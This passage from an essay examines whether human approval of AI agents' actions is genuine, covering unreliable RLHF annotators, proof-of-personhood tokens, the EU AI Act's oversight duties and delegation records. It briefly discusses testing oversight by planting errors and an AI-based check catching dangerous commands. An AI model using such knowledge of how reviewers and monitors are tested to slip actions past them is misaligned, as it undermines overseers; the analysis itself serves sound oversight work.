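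A limited number of unreliable annotators can still change the results considerably. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They studied people who answer without a settled opinion, not people who consult models. Filtering for consistency might even favour people who consult models, since Xu and Malkin found that suspected model answers resembled one another more than human answers did.

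### What proof of personhood establishes

Some companies respond to such problems by asking for proof that a human is involved. World, whose approval package Breckenridge and colleagues examined, scans people's irises and gives them a credential called World ID. Worldcoin Foundation's *The New World ID* (2026) describes it as a private way for someone to prove they are a "real, unique human". Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports integrations with Zoom, DocuSign, Tinder and others. According to ForkLog, the software company Vercel lets developers require this check at any step of an agent's work.

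Proof of uniqueness would make it harder for one person to pose as 40 survey takers, but it wouldn't show where that person's answers came from. World also offers face authentication, which is meant to stop people from selling or stealing IDs, according to *World ID Implementing PoP at Scale*, WorldDAO's copy of the project's white paper. The bookkeeper would pass every face check because he is the right person and is present.

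World also lets a verified person delegate a World ID to an agent, which can then prove that a unique human is behind it (The Defiant, *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*). A website might reasonably use this proof to limit each person to one free trial. But if a bank treated it as approval of a payment, the bank could make a payment no human had seen.

*Clear Human Web* (2026), a design for websites that admit only people and the programs they vouch for, is explicit about this limit. An issuer checks someone's European digital identity and gives her software a batch of anonymous tokens. Each token opens one session on a given website. If issuer $i$ hands out $k_i$ tokens in a period, the number of visitors $N$ that one person can be on a site is

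$$N \le \sum_i k_i,$$

where the sum covers the issuers that the site accepts. With two issuers and 20 tokens from each, one person could appear as at most 40 visitors. The bound assumes honest issuers and one pseudonym per person at each of them, and today's identity wallets don't enforce the second condition.

The tokens limit how many visits she can vouch for, but the website can't tell whether the visitor is her, a program she has authorised, or a stranger renting her tokens. By default, the tokens also aren't tied to one website, so a dishonest site could present a visitor's token elsewhere, much as the restaurant used Alice's answers at the jeweller's. The design also offers site-specific tokens, but fetching one reveals to the issuer when she is visiting a site, so the default accepts weaker binding to protect her privacy.

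*Verified Human Root Attestation* (2026), an individual draft posted with the IETF, comes closer to addressing approval. It argues that no standard element yet shows that an identified person, verified as live and present, stands behind an agent's recorded action, and it proposes a record of a biometric check to show this. Such a record could prevent the bookkeeper from lending his phone to a colleague, but it would be equally valid whether he had studied the invoice or copied the chatbot's advice.

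### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most detailed legal duty of this kind. It covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. An agent that ranks job applicants could be high-risk, but one that pays a shop's invoices probably would not be.

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. A reviewer who passes every case to a second machine has given in to that tendency, but the article does not expressly ban consulting one.

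The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two suitably qualified and authorised people have separately checked and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. The two people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator, according to a recital (an explanatory passage in the Act) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

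A second reviewer strengthens the safeguard only if the two reviewers judge the match independently. If both show it to the same chatbot, one error by the chatbot can mislead them both, as the shared display misled Bybit's signers. The word "separately" counts against doing this, but a log with two signatures wouldn't show whether they had.

None of this applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws. Under the original schedule, every rule would have applied by 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed that schedule in July, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

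Regulators will also have to decide what counts as compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist might require that a named person approved each decision, and the bookkeeper's records would pass. In an experiment, testers could insert known errors and count how many the reviewers catch, as Anthropic did with its planted command. This would expose reviewers who approve everything, but a reviewer who relied on a good model might do very well.

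### When delegation is reasonable

That last possibility supports a serious objection to treating delegation as fraud. The owner hired a bookkeeper so that she wouldn't have to read invoices herself, and few people would say she was evading responsibility. If software catches more bad payments than the bookkeeper does, as Anthropic's check caught more dangerous commands than its testers did, insisting on his unaided judgement could cost her money. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because researchers are poor at detecting model use even in written answers.

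The objection is persuasive where the owner wants a good outcome and knows how the decision is made. *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation*, a 2025 position paper, calls for explicit grants of authority and agents that others can identify as AI. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which ties an agent to the human responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act. In its example, Alice lets an agent trade up to 50,000 dollars between two set times and can revoke the permission early. Organisations could keep such grants alongside those they give to staff. *Provable Authority* checks agents against the same record of authority that governs human delegates, including limits on each transaction and the total.

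The owner could then let a model approve payments under 500 euros and have the bookkeeper decide the rest. The log would show the model as the approver of the small payments, so she could compare its mistakes with the bookkeeper's. If he secretly hands his decisions to a chatbot, she can't make that comparison. She also counts two checks where there may be only one, for instance if the chatbot runs on the same model as the agent that proposed the payment.

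The bookkeeper has a reason to be open about what he does, because responsibility can be traced to him. Under the architecture in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an approval given without evaluation still counts as the approver's own act, as it would if he had signed a document unread. He couldn't escape blame for a bad payment by saying the chatbot had recommended it.

But the rule assigns blame after the loss and does nothing to prevent it, as the paper acknowledges. It can also be unfair, because an employer can send a reviewer hundreds of requests a day, more than anyone could evaluate, and still hold him responsible for each one. The paper does not solve the problem of how to present requests to a person at that volume and speed. Whoever set the workload should therefore share responsibility, and a useful record would include how many requests the reviewer faced and how long he had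 for each.

Disclosing the machine's role isn't enough when someone has asked specifically for human judgement. A developer can't learn what people prefer from a machine-made ranking, even one labelled as such. Similarly, two reviewers who admit that a chatbot confirmed a face match haven't supplied the two human verifications that Article 14 requires.
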